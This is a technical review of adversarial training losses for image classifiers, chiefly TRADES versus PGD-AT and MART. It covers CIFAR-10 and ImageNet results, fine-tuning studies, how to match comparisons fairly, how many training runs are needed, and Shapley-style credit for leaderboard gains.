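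A fair test would vary $\lambda$ in the mixed loss and $\beta$ in TRADES under one training recipe, then plot clean accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy for each. None of the matched comparisons of PGD-AT, TRADES and MART includes a mixed loss. Because adding clean images to PGD-AT raises its clean accuracy, this test would mainly cover TRADES at low values of $\beta$. Comparing PGD-AT with TRADES at $\beta=6$ would require changing a setting that lowers PGD-AT's clean accuracy, such as the training radius.

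### Comparisons under AutoAttack

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trained PGD-AT and TRADES five times each on ResNet-18, with a penalty weight of 6 for TRADES. They also trained both methods with squared error, $\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$, in place of the KL divergence. (For PGD-AT, where one of the two distributions is the true label, the KL divergence is the same as cross-entropy.)

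| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, KL | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| TRADES, KL | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| PGD-AT, squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |

With the standard losses, TRADES has 0.75 points more robust accuracy than PGD-AT and 0.99 points less clean accuracy, so neither method is better on both. Squared-error PGD-AT has higher average robust and clean accuracy than standard TRADES, although its robust lead of 0.27 points could be chance. When both methods use squared error, they are equally robust, but TRADES has 1.37 points more clean accuracy, a difference far larger than the spread between runs. This is better evidence for the TRADES form of the loss than the comparison with standard losses, because TRADES gains clean accuracy without losing robust accuracy. The result is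 for one small network on one dataset.

Pang, Lin and colleagues chose squared error because of their argument about what causes the trade-off. PGD-AT trains the network to give the same class probabilities everywhere within the radius, even where the correct probabilities would change slightly. They argue that this makes networks too smooth, and propose comparing the network's output on each altered image with the correct probabilities for that image. Those probabilities are unknown for photographs, but if the comparison uses a true distance, the usual loss gives upper and lower bounds on the new one. Plain distances trained poorly, so they used a squared distance.

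They also prove that PGD-AT and TRADES are closely related when both use a true distance. For one image with label $y$, let $A=\max_{x'} D(y,p(x'))$ be the PGD-AT loss and $T = D(y,p(x)) + \beta\max_{x'} D(p(x),p(x'))$ the TRADES loss. For any $\beta\ge 1$,

$$A \;\le\; T \;\le\; (1+2\beta)\,A.$$

The left side holds because the path from the label to the altered prediction through the clean one can't be shorter than the direct path. For the right side, the clean image is within the radius, so $D(y,p(x))\le A$. The clean and altered predictions are each within $A$ of the label, so they are within $2A$ of each other. Making one loss very small therefore makes the other small too. But at $\beta=6$ the upper bound is 13 times the lower one, so different networks can still minimise the two losses. The KL divergence and squared error are not true distances, so the result doesn't apply directly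 to the networks in the table.

Pang, Lin and colleagues then swept the weight for squared-error TRADES on a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images.

| $\beta$ | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |

The network with $\beta=4$ matches or beats those with $\beta=5$ and $\beta=6$ on both clean and robust accuracy. Lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 3 adds almost two points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy about the same. Fixing $\beta$ at 6 in a comparison can therefore overstate how much clean accuracy TRADES has to lose, at least with this loss and this much data.

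*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) compares full curves of clean against robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only for TRADES and the paper's own method, DBAT. DBAT treats the adversarial images of each class as a separate class, so CIFAR-10 has twenty classes in training, and merges each pair for the final prediction. At its default weight, DBAT has 95.01% clean and 40.08% robust accuracy. Raising the weight on the adversarial images from 0.1 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 96.81% to 92.56% and raised robust accuracy from 18.40% to 45.91%. TRADES could not match DBAT's clean accuracy without losing nearly all its robustness, while DBAT's robust accuracy stayed well below the 53.08% of the released TRADES network.

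### A usable dial and a choice of values

Even if TRADES only moved networks along the same curve of clean against robust accuracy as PGD-AT, it would be useful as an easy way to choose a point on that curve. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) notes that two strong rival methods, IAAT and PLS, have no explicit setting for this trade-off. In the sweeps above, varying $\beta$ covers a far wider range of trade-offs than varying the training radius did in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, though a mixed loss might cover much of that range too.

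Adjusting $\beta$ is also slow, because each new value requires training another network. Mixed classifiers avoid this by combining the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, with a weight that the user can change at test time. *MixedNUTS* (2024) found that such classifiers have a much better trade-off curve than TRADES. They need two networks, so part of the gain could come from size. The paper tested a larger TRADES network, which did no better than the original, but it suggests that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network.

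Choosing a point on the curve is a decision about values that no benchmark can settle. Zhang and colleagues built TRADES for users who want to weight the two kinds of error differently. Levi and Kontorovich argue that some applications, such as autonomous vehicles and health monitoring, can't sacrifice clean accuracy at all. To see how much the weighting matters, suppose that a share $q$ of all images comes from an attacker and that every mistake costs the same. Expected accuracy is then

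$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

With the standard losses in the five-run comparison, TRADES beats PGD-AT only if $q$ is above 57%. With the CIFAR-10 results of Gowal and colleagues at the normal radius, $q$ must be above 66%. Few systems face attacks that often, but a single successful attack on a security system may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower both thresholds.

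Combined scores also weight clean accuracy against robustness. Levi and Kontorovich report a score called F1-robust, on which DBAT gets 0.710 and TRADES 0.659, although DBAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 13 points lower. A plain harmonic mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy reverses the order, with 0.56 for DBAT and 0.65 for TRADES.

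## Whether the result holds on other data, larger models and fine-tuning

Nearly all the comparisons so far trained residual networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the few results on CIFAR-100 looked less favourable to TRADES. Many practitioners now fine-tune a network pretrained on a large dataset on their own images instead. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares PGD-AT and TRADES in this setting. TRADES wins by far more than one point, but part of that margin probably comes from how the study trained and scored the networks.

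### Fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks

The study used 40 pretrained networks, or backbones, with roughly 5 to 90 million weights. Some are convolutional networks, such as residual networks, and apply small filters across the image. Others use attention, which relates each part of the image to every other part, and a few combine the two. The six datasets have only 1,020 to 6,922 training images each and cover aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and land seen from above. The three training protocols update all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for five epochs, or only the final layer for 50 epochs. Combining every backbone, dataset and protocol with each of two losses gives 1,440 configurations.

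Both losses used the same ten-step training attack, which maximises cross-entropy within a radius of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, common perturbations such as noise, blur and snow, and AutoAttack's attacks under three distances: L-infinity, L2, and L1, which adds up all the changes to an image. Each configuration therefore has 30 accuracies, one for each pairing of a dataset with a test. The paper adds them up, and also computes a Borda score, which depends only on rankings:

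$$B(i) = \sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v - \mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big).$$

Here $v$ is one of the 30 pairings and $m_v$ is the number of ranks in it, which is at most 80 because each protocol has 40 backbones and two losses. A configuration that ranked first in every pairing would score 2,370.

When all weights were updated for 50 epochs, the ten highest-ranked models were all trained with TRADES. The top model was a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a Borda score of 2,281 and an average accuracy of 66.0% over the 30 tests. The same backbone trained with PGD-AT scored 1,922 and averaged 53.3%.

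The paper reports both scores for every configuration, so readers can compare the two losses on each backbone. The table groups the backbones first by size and then by type. The last column shows the average difference in accuracy over the 30 tests.

| Backbones | Number | TRADES has the higher Borda score | Average TRADES gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5–10 million weights) | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
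| Medium (25–30 million) | 14 | 11 | 8.0 |
| Large (80–90 million) | 19 | 17 | 9.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 11 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Other convolutional | 5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Attention | 18 | 15 | 7.3 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 5 | 15.4 |

TRADES wins on 31 of the 40 backbones, with an average gain of 8.5 points and a median gain of 6.6. If the backbones were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Eleven are versions of ConvNeXt, so they are not independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

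*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that the odds of TRADES winning rise steeply with model size, and that the effect is significant in the 50-epoch protocol. The counts in the table show the same pattern, with odds of 17 to 2 for large backbones and 3 to 4 for small ones. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.03. But seven of the large backbones are ConvNeXts and none of the small ones are, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the architecture.

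The paper also concludes that TRADES helps convolutional and hybrid networks most and makes no difference for attention-based ones, but both claims need qualifying. Among convolutional networks, TRADES has a higher Borda score than PGD-AT on every ConvNeXt but on no other backbone. The two ResNet-50 backbones, which are the most similar to the networks in the CIFAR-10 studies, both rank higher with PGD-AT, although one has a slightly higher average accuracy with TRADES. For attention-based networks, the paper compares group averages, which vary a lot because some backbones are much better than others. Comparing the losses on the same backbone removes that variation, and TRADES then wins 15 times out of 18.

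### Why the lead is so large

The paper fixed the penalty weight $\beta$ at 1, arguing that PGD-AT has no such weight, so tuning $\beta$ would give TRADES an unfair extra degree of freedom. It adds that other fields commonly give a KL term a weight of 1 as a baseline. The first reason has some merit, but 1 is itself an unusual choice. On CIFAR-10, Stutz found that TRADES with a weight of 1 was five points less robust than PGD-AT under AutoAttack. Low weights can also cause gradient masking on datasets with many classes, and five of these six datasets have at least 37 classes.

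A low weight favours clean accuracy, which raises the average score because two of the five tests, clean images and common perturbations, involve no attacker. The paper finds that accuracy on these two is closely correlated. If TRADES gained 20 points on each of them and lost 3 points under each of the three attacks, its average accuracy would rise by 6.2 points, close to the median gain in the study, even though its accuracy under attack, which the CIFAR-10 papers measure, had fallen. The published rankings combine all five tests, so they can't rule this out.

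Some of the largest gains seem more likely to come from failed PGD-AT runs than from the loss. One medium ConvNeXt, pretrained on one version of ImageNet and then another, averaged 55.0% with TRADES and 29.9% with PGD-AT. When the same architecture was pretrained on only one of the two versions, it averaged 43.7% or 47.3% with PGD-AT, depending on which version was used. The extra pretraining seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the search for training settings may have gone wrong. That search was limited to 140 minutes per configuration and compared settings using the configuration's own loss on part of the validation data.

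TRADES may be easier to train under these conditions. Its loss includes cross-entropy on clean images, which a pretrained network can learn from straight away, while PGD-AT trains only on attacked images. Easier training would help someone with little time to tune, but it wouldn't show that TRADES gives better networks when both methods are well tuned. A few failed runs can't explain the whole result, since the median gain is also large.

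The evaluation may also overstate robustness. The appendix describes cycling through the perturbations from one test image to the next, which suggests that each image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. For the released TRADES network on CIFAR-10, accuracy averages 55.3% across the four individual attacks, compared with 53.1% under the full ensemble. For the early-stopped PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues, the figures are 56.4% and 53.4%. An error of 2 to 3 points is small compared with an 8.5-point gain, but it is as large as the differences in dispute on CIFAR-10.

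The lead disappears in the five-epoch protocol, where each loss has the higher Borda score on 20 backbones. This is weak evidence about the losses, because many of the networks had barely learned the task. Random guessing would average 1.8% on these datasets, and 22 of the 80 configurations averaged under 3.4%. When only the final layer was trained, PGD-AT ranked first and TRADES second, both on the same robustly pretrained backbone.

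Five of the backbones were adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, all with PGD-AT. The paper reports that such backbones do better when fine-tuned with a different loss, since the best configuration switched losses on five of the six datasets (p = 0.041). But switching always meant changing to TRADES, so the finding can't be separated from a general advantage for TRADES. The p-value also looks too low. Half of the configurations involve a switch, so if switching made no difference, the best configuration would still involve one on at least five of six datasets with a probability of 0.11.

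### Training from scratch on ImageNet

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* says its result extends earlier work by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, which it credits with finding TRADES most effective for training from scratch. That study was mainly about architecture. It trained 20 kinds of network with PGD-AT under one recipe, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with TRADES and found that its conclusions about architecture still held. With PGD-AT, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 28.0% to 45.8% across architectures, a far wider spread than any matched comparison of losses has produced on CIFAR-10.

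Two large studies of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much bigger images, focus on the training recipe and use the PGD-AT loss as their standard. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 55 networks and examined which training techniques help at this scale. It examined only techniques that earlier studies had found to matter (data augmentation, weight decay, label smoothing, weight averaging and pretraining), and none of these is an alternative loss.

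In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) measured how much such techniques can help. They trained with a two-step attack at a radius of 4/255 and added one improvement at a time. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, on 5,000 validation images. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, a network based on attention. The convolutional stem replaces its first layer with a short stack of convolutions.

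| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ViT-S with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Starting from a network trained on clean ImageNet images | 41.6% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy data augmentation as well | 46.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The three changes to training add between 11.5 and 13.7 points with the loss unchanged. Their effects also depend on one another. Heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt training fail from random starting weights, but added 4.9 points when training started from an accurate network. A comparison of two losses on ImageNet would have to match all three changes, and its result might differ between rows of the table.

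Some of the settings that mattered most on CIFAR-10 seem to matter little on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues found that varying weight decay and label smoothing around their default values made no difference to robustness, and that weight averaging had little or no effect. If these effects don't carry over from CIFAR-10, there is no strong reason to assume that the one-point TRADES lead does, and it could be larger, smaller or reversed on ImageNet.

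### Generated images and very large networks

Part of TRADES's reputation also comes from leaderboards. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* notes that many of the best published results come from networks trained with TRADES, and cites work that added images generated by diffusion models as an example. It also says that researchers training the largest robust networks currently prefer PGD-AT. It mentions memory as one obstacle to using TRADES, because existing code has to store two passes through the network at once.

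These preferences are weak evidence about which loss is better. A record set by training with TRADES on millions of generated images doesn't show that PGD-AT would have done worse with the same images, and a team may keep the loss from an earlier record simply because it worked. Pang, Lin and colleagues varied the penalty weight of squared-error TRADES with a million generated images, but that sweep doesn't compare TRADES with other losses.

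The matched comparison with 500,000 extra images is more informative, although those were real photographs. The extra data hardly reduced the advantage of TRADES over PGD-AT, which went from 1.11 to 1.04 points. One might have expected a larger drop, because TRADES overfits less than PGD-AT and extra images reduce overfitting with both losses. Finding out whether the advantage also persists with a hundred times as many generated images would take a new experiment in which both losses use the same images, network and amount of computation.

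### Pretrained transformers on CIFAR-10

*PRBench* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who did not write the TRADES paper, is a more conventional test of larger networks. It covers 229 networks, including five pretrained transformers that were trained on CIFAR-10 with each loss. The radius was 8/255, the penalty weight was 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART, and training lasted 100 epochs. The next table shows TRADES's lead over PGD-AT on each of the five transformers and on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The last two columns show overfitting, measured as the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images under PGD-20.

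| Network | TRADES lead, AutoAttack | TRADES lead, clean | Overfitting, PGD-AT | Overfitting, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny (5 million weights) | 0.97 | 1.14 | 7.31 | 7.35 |
| ResNet-18 (12 million) | 2.65 | −0.49 | 25.02 | 16.12 |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | 3.74 | −5.65 | 39.58 | 18.71 |
| DeiT-Small (22 million) | 4.59 | −4.50 | 41.25 | 18.14 |
| ViT-Base (86 million) | 4.33 | −3.39 | 35.82 | 10.87 |
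| ViT-Large (307 million) | 3.84 | −2.50 | 51.55 | 34.97 |

TRADES's lead over PGD-AT under AutoAttack follows the difference in overfitting between the two methods more closely than it follows network size. On four of the five transformers, PGD-AT overfits by 17 to 25 points more than TRADES, and TRADES leads by about four points. On the fifth, DeiT-Tiny, the two methods overfit equally and TRADES leads by about one point, as in the matched CIFAR-10 studies. On ResNet-18, both the difference in overfitting and the lead fall between these values. The four-point leads are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that TRADES suits larger networks.

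Training for too long could explain this. The learning rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, and the listed settings include no early stopping. The PGD-AT transformers also have low robust accuracy and high clean accuracy, the usual signs of robust overfitting. Early stopping would probably help PGD-AT more than TRADES and reduce TRADES's lead, perhaps to the one point seen on DeiT-Tiny. With only six networks, the size of the effect is uncertain.

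Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why penalising changed predictions might reduce overfitting. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss contains a term for how abruptly the gradient can change as the weights change. Adding a squared penalty with weight $\lambda$ to PGD-AT changes this term by

$$2\lambda\gamma\big(\nu^2 b + 2\nu L L_\theta\big) - 2L_\theta(1-\nu),$$

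where $\gamma$ is the radius and $\nu$ is the largest possible distance between the clean and altered predictions. The constants $L$ and $L_\theta$ limit how fast the network's output changes with the image and with the weights, and $b$ does the same for the output's gradient as the image changes. If $\nu$ is close to zero, the first part nearly vanishes and the second makes the term smaller. But the definition takes $\nu$ over every permitted setting of the weights, not just those that training reaches, so a successful run doesn't by itself make it small. The theorem also covers a form of logit pairing, not TRADES. It makes the idea plausible without explaining the numbers in the table.

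MART does worse than TRADES under AutoAttack on all six networks. Compared with PGD-AT, it is 0.8 points less robust on DeiT-Tiny and 1.4 to 3.4 points more robust on the other transformers, but its clean accuracy is 4 to 11 points lower. On ResNet-18, MART again scores best under PGD-20, a weak attack, where it leads TRADES by 0.69 points. It trails TRADES by 2.05 points under AutoAttack, even though the learning rate and weight decay came from the MART paper.

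The KL divergence may not be essential to the TRADES result. The benchmark defines clean logit pairing as cross-entropy on clean images plus the squared difference between the predictions on clean and altered images, which is close to TRADES with squared error in place of the KL divergence. Under AutoAttack, it scores 0.06 to 1.40 points higher than standard TRADES on four of the six networks, and 1.16 and 1.98 points lower on the other two.

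### Random perturbations instead of attacks

The main purpose of the benchmark is to measure a different kind of robustness. A system without an attacker may never meet the worst perturbation within the radius. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a correct answer survives a random perturbation $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate it from 100 random perturbations per image and average over the test images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. A radius of 0.03 is about the usual 8/255, and 0.12 is four times as large. The last two columns are these results multiplied by clean accuracy, which is approximately the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under noise.

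| Training | Clean | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD-AT | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| MART | 82.26% | 99.56% | 93.93% | 81.9% | 77.3% |
| PGD-AT with KL search | 87.55% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

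PGD-AT overtakes TRADES, by 0.08 points at the smaller radius and 0.30 at the larger one. PGD-AT also leads on the five transformers at the larger radius, by 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the reversal is small but consistent. On a stricter measure, the share of images classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, TRADES leads again on ResNet-18, by 98.22% to 98.01%. These differences between single training runs are too small to justify choosing one loss over the other.

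The conclusion by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" holds only for images that the network already classifies correctly. Across all images, ordinary training classifies about nine percentage points more correctly than PGD-AT at the smaller radius, because its clean accuracy is much higher. Adversarial training does better only when the noise is strong.

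Clean accuracy also explains why the last method in the table does so well. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points above that of standard PGD-AT, while its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.6 points below, the same kind of trade-off Gowal and colleagues found when they tested this combination. The trade-off helps under random noise, where the method's accuracy is more than three points above both PGD-AT and TRADES at each radius.

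## What a fair comparison requires and what can be credited to a method

In comparisons with matched settings, TRADES has ranged from half a point behind PGD-AT to several points ahead. Different datasets and networks explain some of that range, but the studies also matched different things. Researchers can match two losses on training recipe, amount of tuning, computation or clean accuracy, and each choice can favour one loss over the other.

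### Four ways to match two methods

Comparisons usually train both losses with an identical recipe, which isolates the effect of the loss only if both work best under similar settings. Gowal and colleagues note that the best learning-rate schedule may differ between PGD-AT and TRADES. Their own schedule, which drops the rate suddenly at two points, was the product of years of work on adversarial training with wide residual networks. When they trained PGD-AT with a smooth cosine decline instead, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%, and an exponential decline gave 47.73%. The default of 200 epochs was also the best of the four lengths they tried, with 47.25% for 50 epochs, 49.89% for 100 and 50.16% for 400. PGD-AT therefore trained under settings close to its best, but they report no such check for TRADES. If TRADES works better under other settings, its 1.11-point lead is an underestimate.

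A shared recipe can also favour TRADES. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested several batch sizes, levels of label smoothing and values of $\beta$, always with the TRADES loss. PGD-AT would probably perform below its best under that recipe. Both losses could instead be trained under two recipes, one tuned for each. If the same loss won under both, that would rule out a biased recipe as the reason.

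Tuning effort is equal when each method can have its own settings but both get the same number of trial runs. Researchers often tune their own method but take a rival's results from its released code. Pang and colleagues warn that this makes some effective methods look worse than they are, as happened to TRADES with a poorly chosen weight decay.

Even with equal tuning budgets, the comparison depends on which settings can be tuned. Tuning the training radius gains PGD-AT about a point on CIFAR-10, nearly enough to match TRADES. TRADES seems to gain less from tuning $\beta$, at least with plenty of data. Wang and colleagues tried seven values from 2 to 8 with a million generated images, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 63.03% and 63.35% for all but the lowest $\beta$. Very small budgets put TRADES at a disadvantage because it has one more setting to search.

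Equalizing computation makes little difference when comparing TRADES with PGD-AT. TRADES needs one extra forward pass per update, to get the prediction on the clean image. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that TRADES takes 1.08 times as much computation as PGD-AT with ten attack steps and 1.3 times as much with a single step. In the ten-step case, training PGD-AT for 216 epochs instead of 200 would make up the difference. On CIFAR-10 alone, the extra epochs would probably not improve PGD-AT, since doubling the training length made it slightly worse.

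Longer training helps more with generated images. Wang and colleagues gained 1.97 points under AutoAttack by doubling the epochs with 20 million images. If the gain is the same for every doubling, 8% more training would add about 0.2 points, which is a fifth of the usual TRADES lead. The correction would be larger for losses that need several extra passes.

Matching clean accuracy favours PGD-AT over TRADES at $\beta=6$, which gives up clean accuracy for robustness, and it is harder still on MART.

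Papers usually compare a robust network's clean accuracy only with that of other robust networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares it with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. For robust CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255, the average gap is 7.59 points. The ordinary WRN-28-10 in this comparison has 96.0% clean accuracy. Measured against that, PGD-AT loses 11.2 points in the study by Gowal and colleagues and TRADES loses 13.3, about a fifth more. These figures depend on which ordinary network is used, and the one RobustBench lists for the same architecture has only 94.78% clean accuracy.

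What to hold equal depends on the question. An identical recipe is best for testing whether the penalty itself has an effect. Someone choosing a method for a real system cares more about getting the best network within a fixed budget for tuning and computation, at a clean accuracy acceptable for the application.

### How many runs a one-point gap needs

None of these choices helps if the gap is smaller than the noise. Suppose that robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.25 points, close to what Gowal and colleagues found for PGD-AT. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $d$ with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, each method needs about

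$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. This formula assumes that researchers know the spread in advance. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need a t-test, which asks for more.

| True gap | Runs per method, spread known | Runs per method, spread estimated |
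|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 points | 16 | 17 |

Three runs of each method are therefore enough to detect a one-point gap about 95% of the time. Two runs of each would detect it only 56% of the time, because they give a very poor estimate of the spread. More runs do not remove luck in the choice of test images; that requires a larger or second test set.

Clean accuracy can be much noisier than robust accuracy. Over the same ten PGD-AT runs, its spread was 1.20 points, about five times as large. Detecting a one-point difference in clean accuracy would then take 23 runs per method, even if the spread were known. Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES lost 2.11 points of clean accuracy. Detecting a difference of that size would take six runs per method, and they report a single TRADES network. Other studies also found lower clean accuracy for TRADES, so the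 loss is probably real, but its size is less certain than that of the gain in robust accuracy.

The spread between runs also depends on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues trained the same TRADES network five times with a million generated images and found a standard deviation of only 0.12 points in robust accuracy, which would make a gap of half a point fairly easy to detect.

Keeping the best of several runs biases the result upward, which looks like a gain. If the runs differ only by chance, the bias is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two, 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points, that is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.38 points.

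Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a new loss, all exactly as good as PGD-AT, and compares the best result with a single PGD-AT run. The new loss will score higher ten times in eleven. Choosing the best version on held-out images reduces this bias, but doesn't remove it if the published score comes from the same images. A simple remedy is to choose the version on held-out images, retrain it with new random seeds, and report the new runs' average score on the test set.

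### Why credit does not add up

Even a precise measurement of what a loss adds applies only to the training recipe used. When Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last one raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.68 points. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint was 0.15 points worse than the last. Early stopping accounted for most of the original gap between TRADES and PGD-AT, but it gives no benefit in that setting.

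Training length depends on the data as well. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for the same network, using the best checkpoint each time.

| | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 54.57% | 53.13% | −1.44 |
| With 20 million generated images | 63.69% | 65.66% | +1.97 |
| Effect of the images | +9.12 | +12.53 | |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right adds 11.09 points. Adding the images first credits them with 9.12 points and longer training with 1.97. Lengthening training first credits the images with 12.53 points, and the longer training appears to do harm. Both accounts are correct, but they differ by more than three points on how much the images add.

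Three factors can be added to a baseline in six possible orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new loss alone adds 4 points, extra data 8 and a larger network 2. The loss and the data both reduce overfitting, so together they add only 9. A larger network gains more from extra data, so those two add 14. The loss and the larger network don't affect each other's gains, so they add 6. All three together add 15.

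| Order in which the factors are added | Loss | Data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, data, network | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss, network, data | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Data, loss, network | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Data, network, loss | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Network, loss, data | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Network, data, loss | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 8.5 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 15, but the loss is credited with between 1 and 4 points. Papers usually report one of two figures. Adding each factor separately to the baseline gives gains of 4 points for the loss and 8 and 2 for the other factors, for a total of 14. Removing each factor from the finished system gives drops of 1 point for the loss and 9 and 6 for the others, for a total of 16. Researchers who want to promote their loss can choose the first test and report a figure four times as large as the second would give.

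The last row is the Shapley share, an idea from the theory of cooperative games. It averages a factor's contribution over every order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors, $S$ is a group of factors that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the gain from using that group alone. In the real example above, the averaged shares are 10.83 points for the images and 0.27 points for longer training.

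Shapley shares add up to the total and do not depend on the order in which the factors were introduced. But computing them requires a trained network for every combination of factors, which means eight networks for three factors and 32 for five, not counting repeats. A Shapley share is also an average, which may not be the figure a team needs. In the invented example, the new loss has a share of 2.5 points, but a team that already has the data and the large network will gain only 1 point from it.

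### Who gets the credit on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

The original PGD-AT network of 2017 has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The leading network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that same network after training, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, and Bunzel lists it first. RobustBench puts it second because an attack that takes the added operation into account lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. A smaller network from Bartoldson and colleagues is third at 71.59%, followed by a redesigned wide residual network at 71.07% and the best network of Wang and colleagues at 70.69%. Bunzel counted 98 robust networks in July 2026, none published after 2024.

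No study has trained every combination needed to compute Shapley shares over this whole period. We can still follow a single path from 44.04% to 73.71%, using Gowal and colleagues' average PGD-AT result, four results from Wang and colleagues, and the current leader's result.

| Change | Accuracy afterwards | Gain, points | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recipe for PGD-AT, including early stopping | 50.80% | 6.76 | 23% |
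| TRADES | – | 1.11 | 4% |
| Weight averaging | – | 1.41 | 5% |
| Activation function, label smoothing and other settings | 54.37% | 1.05 | 4% |
| 50 million generated images | 64.53% | 10.16 | 34% |
| Four times as many epochs, with larger batches | 67.17% | 2.64 | 9% |
| Larger network (WRN-70-16) | 70.69% | 3.52 | 12% |
| More and better images, a still larger network and more computation | 73.71% | 3.02 | 10% |

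Gowal and colleagues measured the gains for TRADES and weight averaging separately, and the row below them shows the rest of the gain in that step. The first row slightly understates the gain from the recipe, because the network at 50.80% has 28 layers and the original had 34. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% with PGD-AT on the original architecture, a gain of 8.15 points.

Generated images contribute the largest share of the rise on this path, and together with the longer training that they make worthwhile, they account for over 40% of it. Their share would be even larger without early stopping. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, 50 million images raised accuracy at the last checkpoint from 45.29% to 64.51%, a gain of 19 points compared with 10 under early stopping. A larger network adds less when there is less data. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 2.19 points with one million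 images and 400 epochs, compared with the 3.52 in the table.

TRADES accounts for between almost nothing and 7% of the rise in every order that researchers have tested on this dataset with similar networks and early stopping. Its lead over PGD-AT ranged from 0.10 points, when PGD-AT was trained with a larger radius, to 2.22 points, with a weight decay of 0.0002.

This estimate has one important gap. Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues trained only with the TRADES loss, so their results don't show how PGD-AT would do with tens of millions of generated images. If PGD-AT failed to train or overfitted with that much data, TRADES would deserve much more credit.

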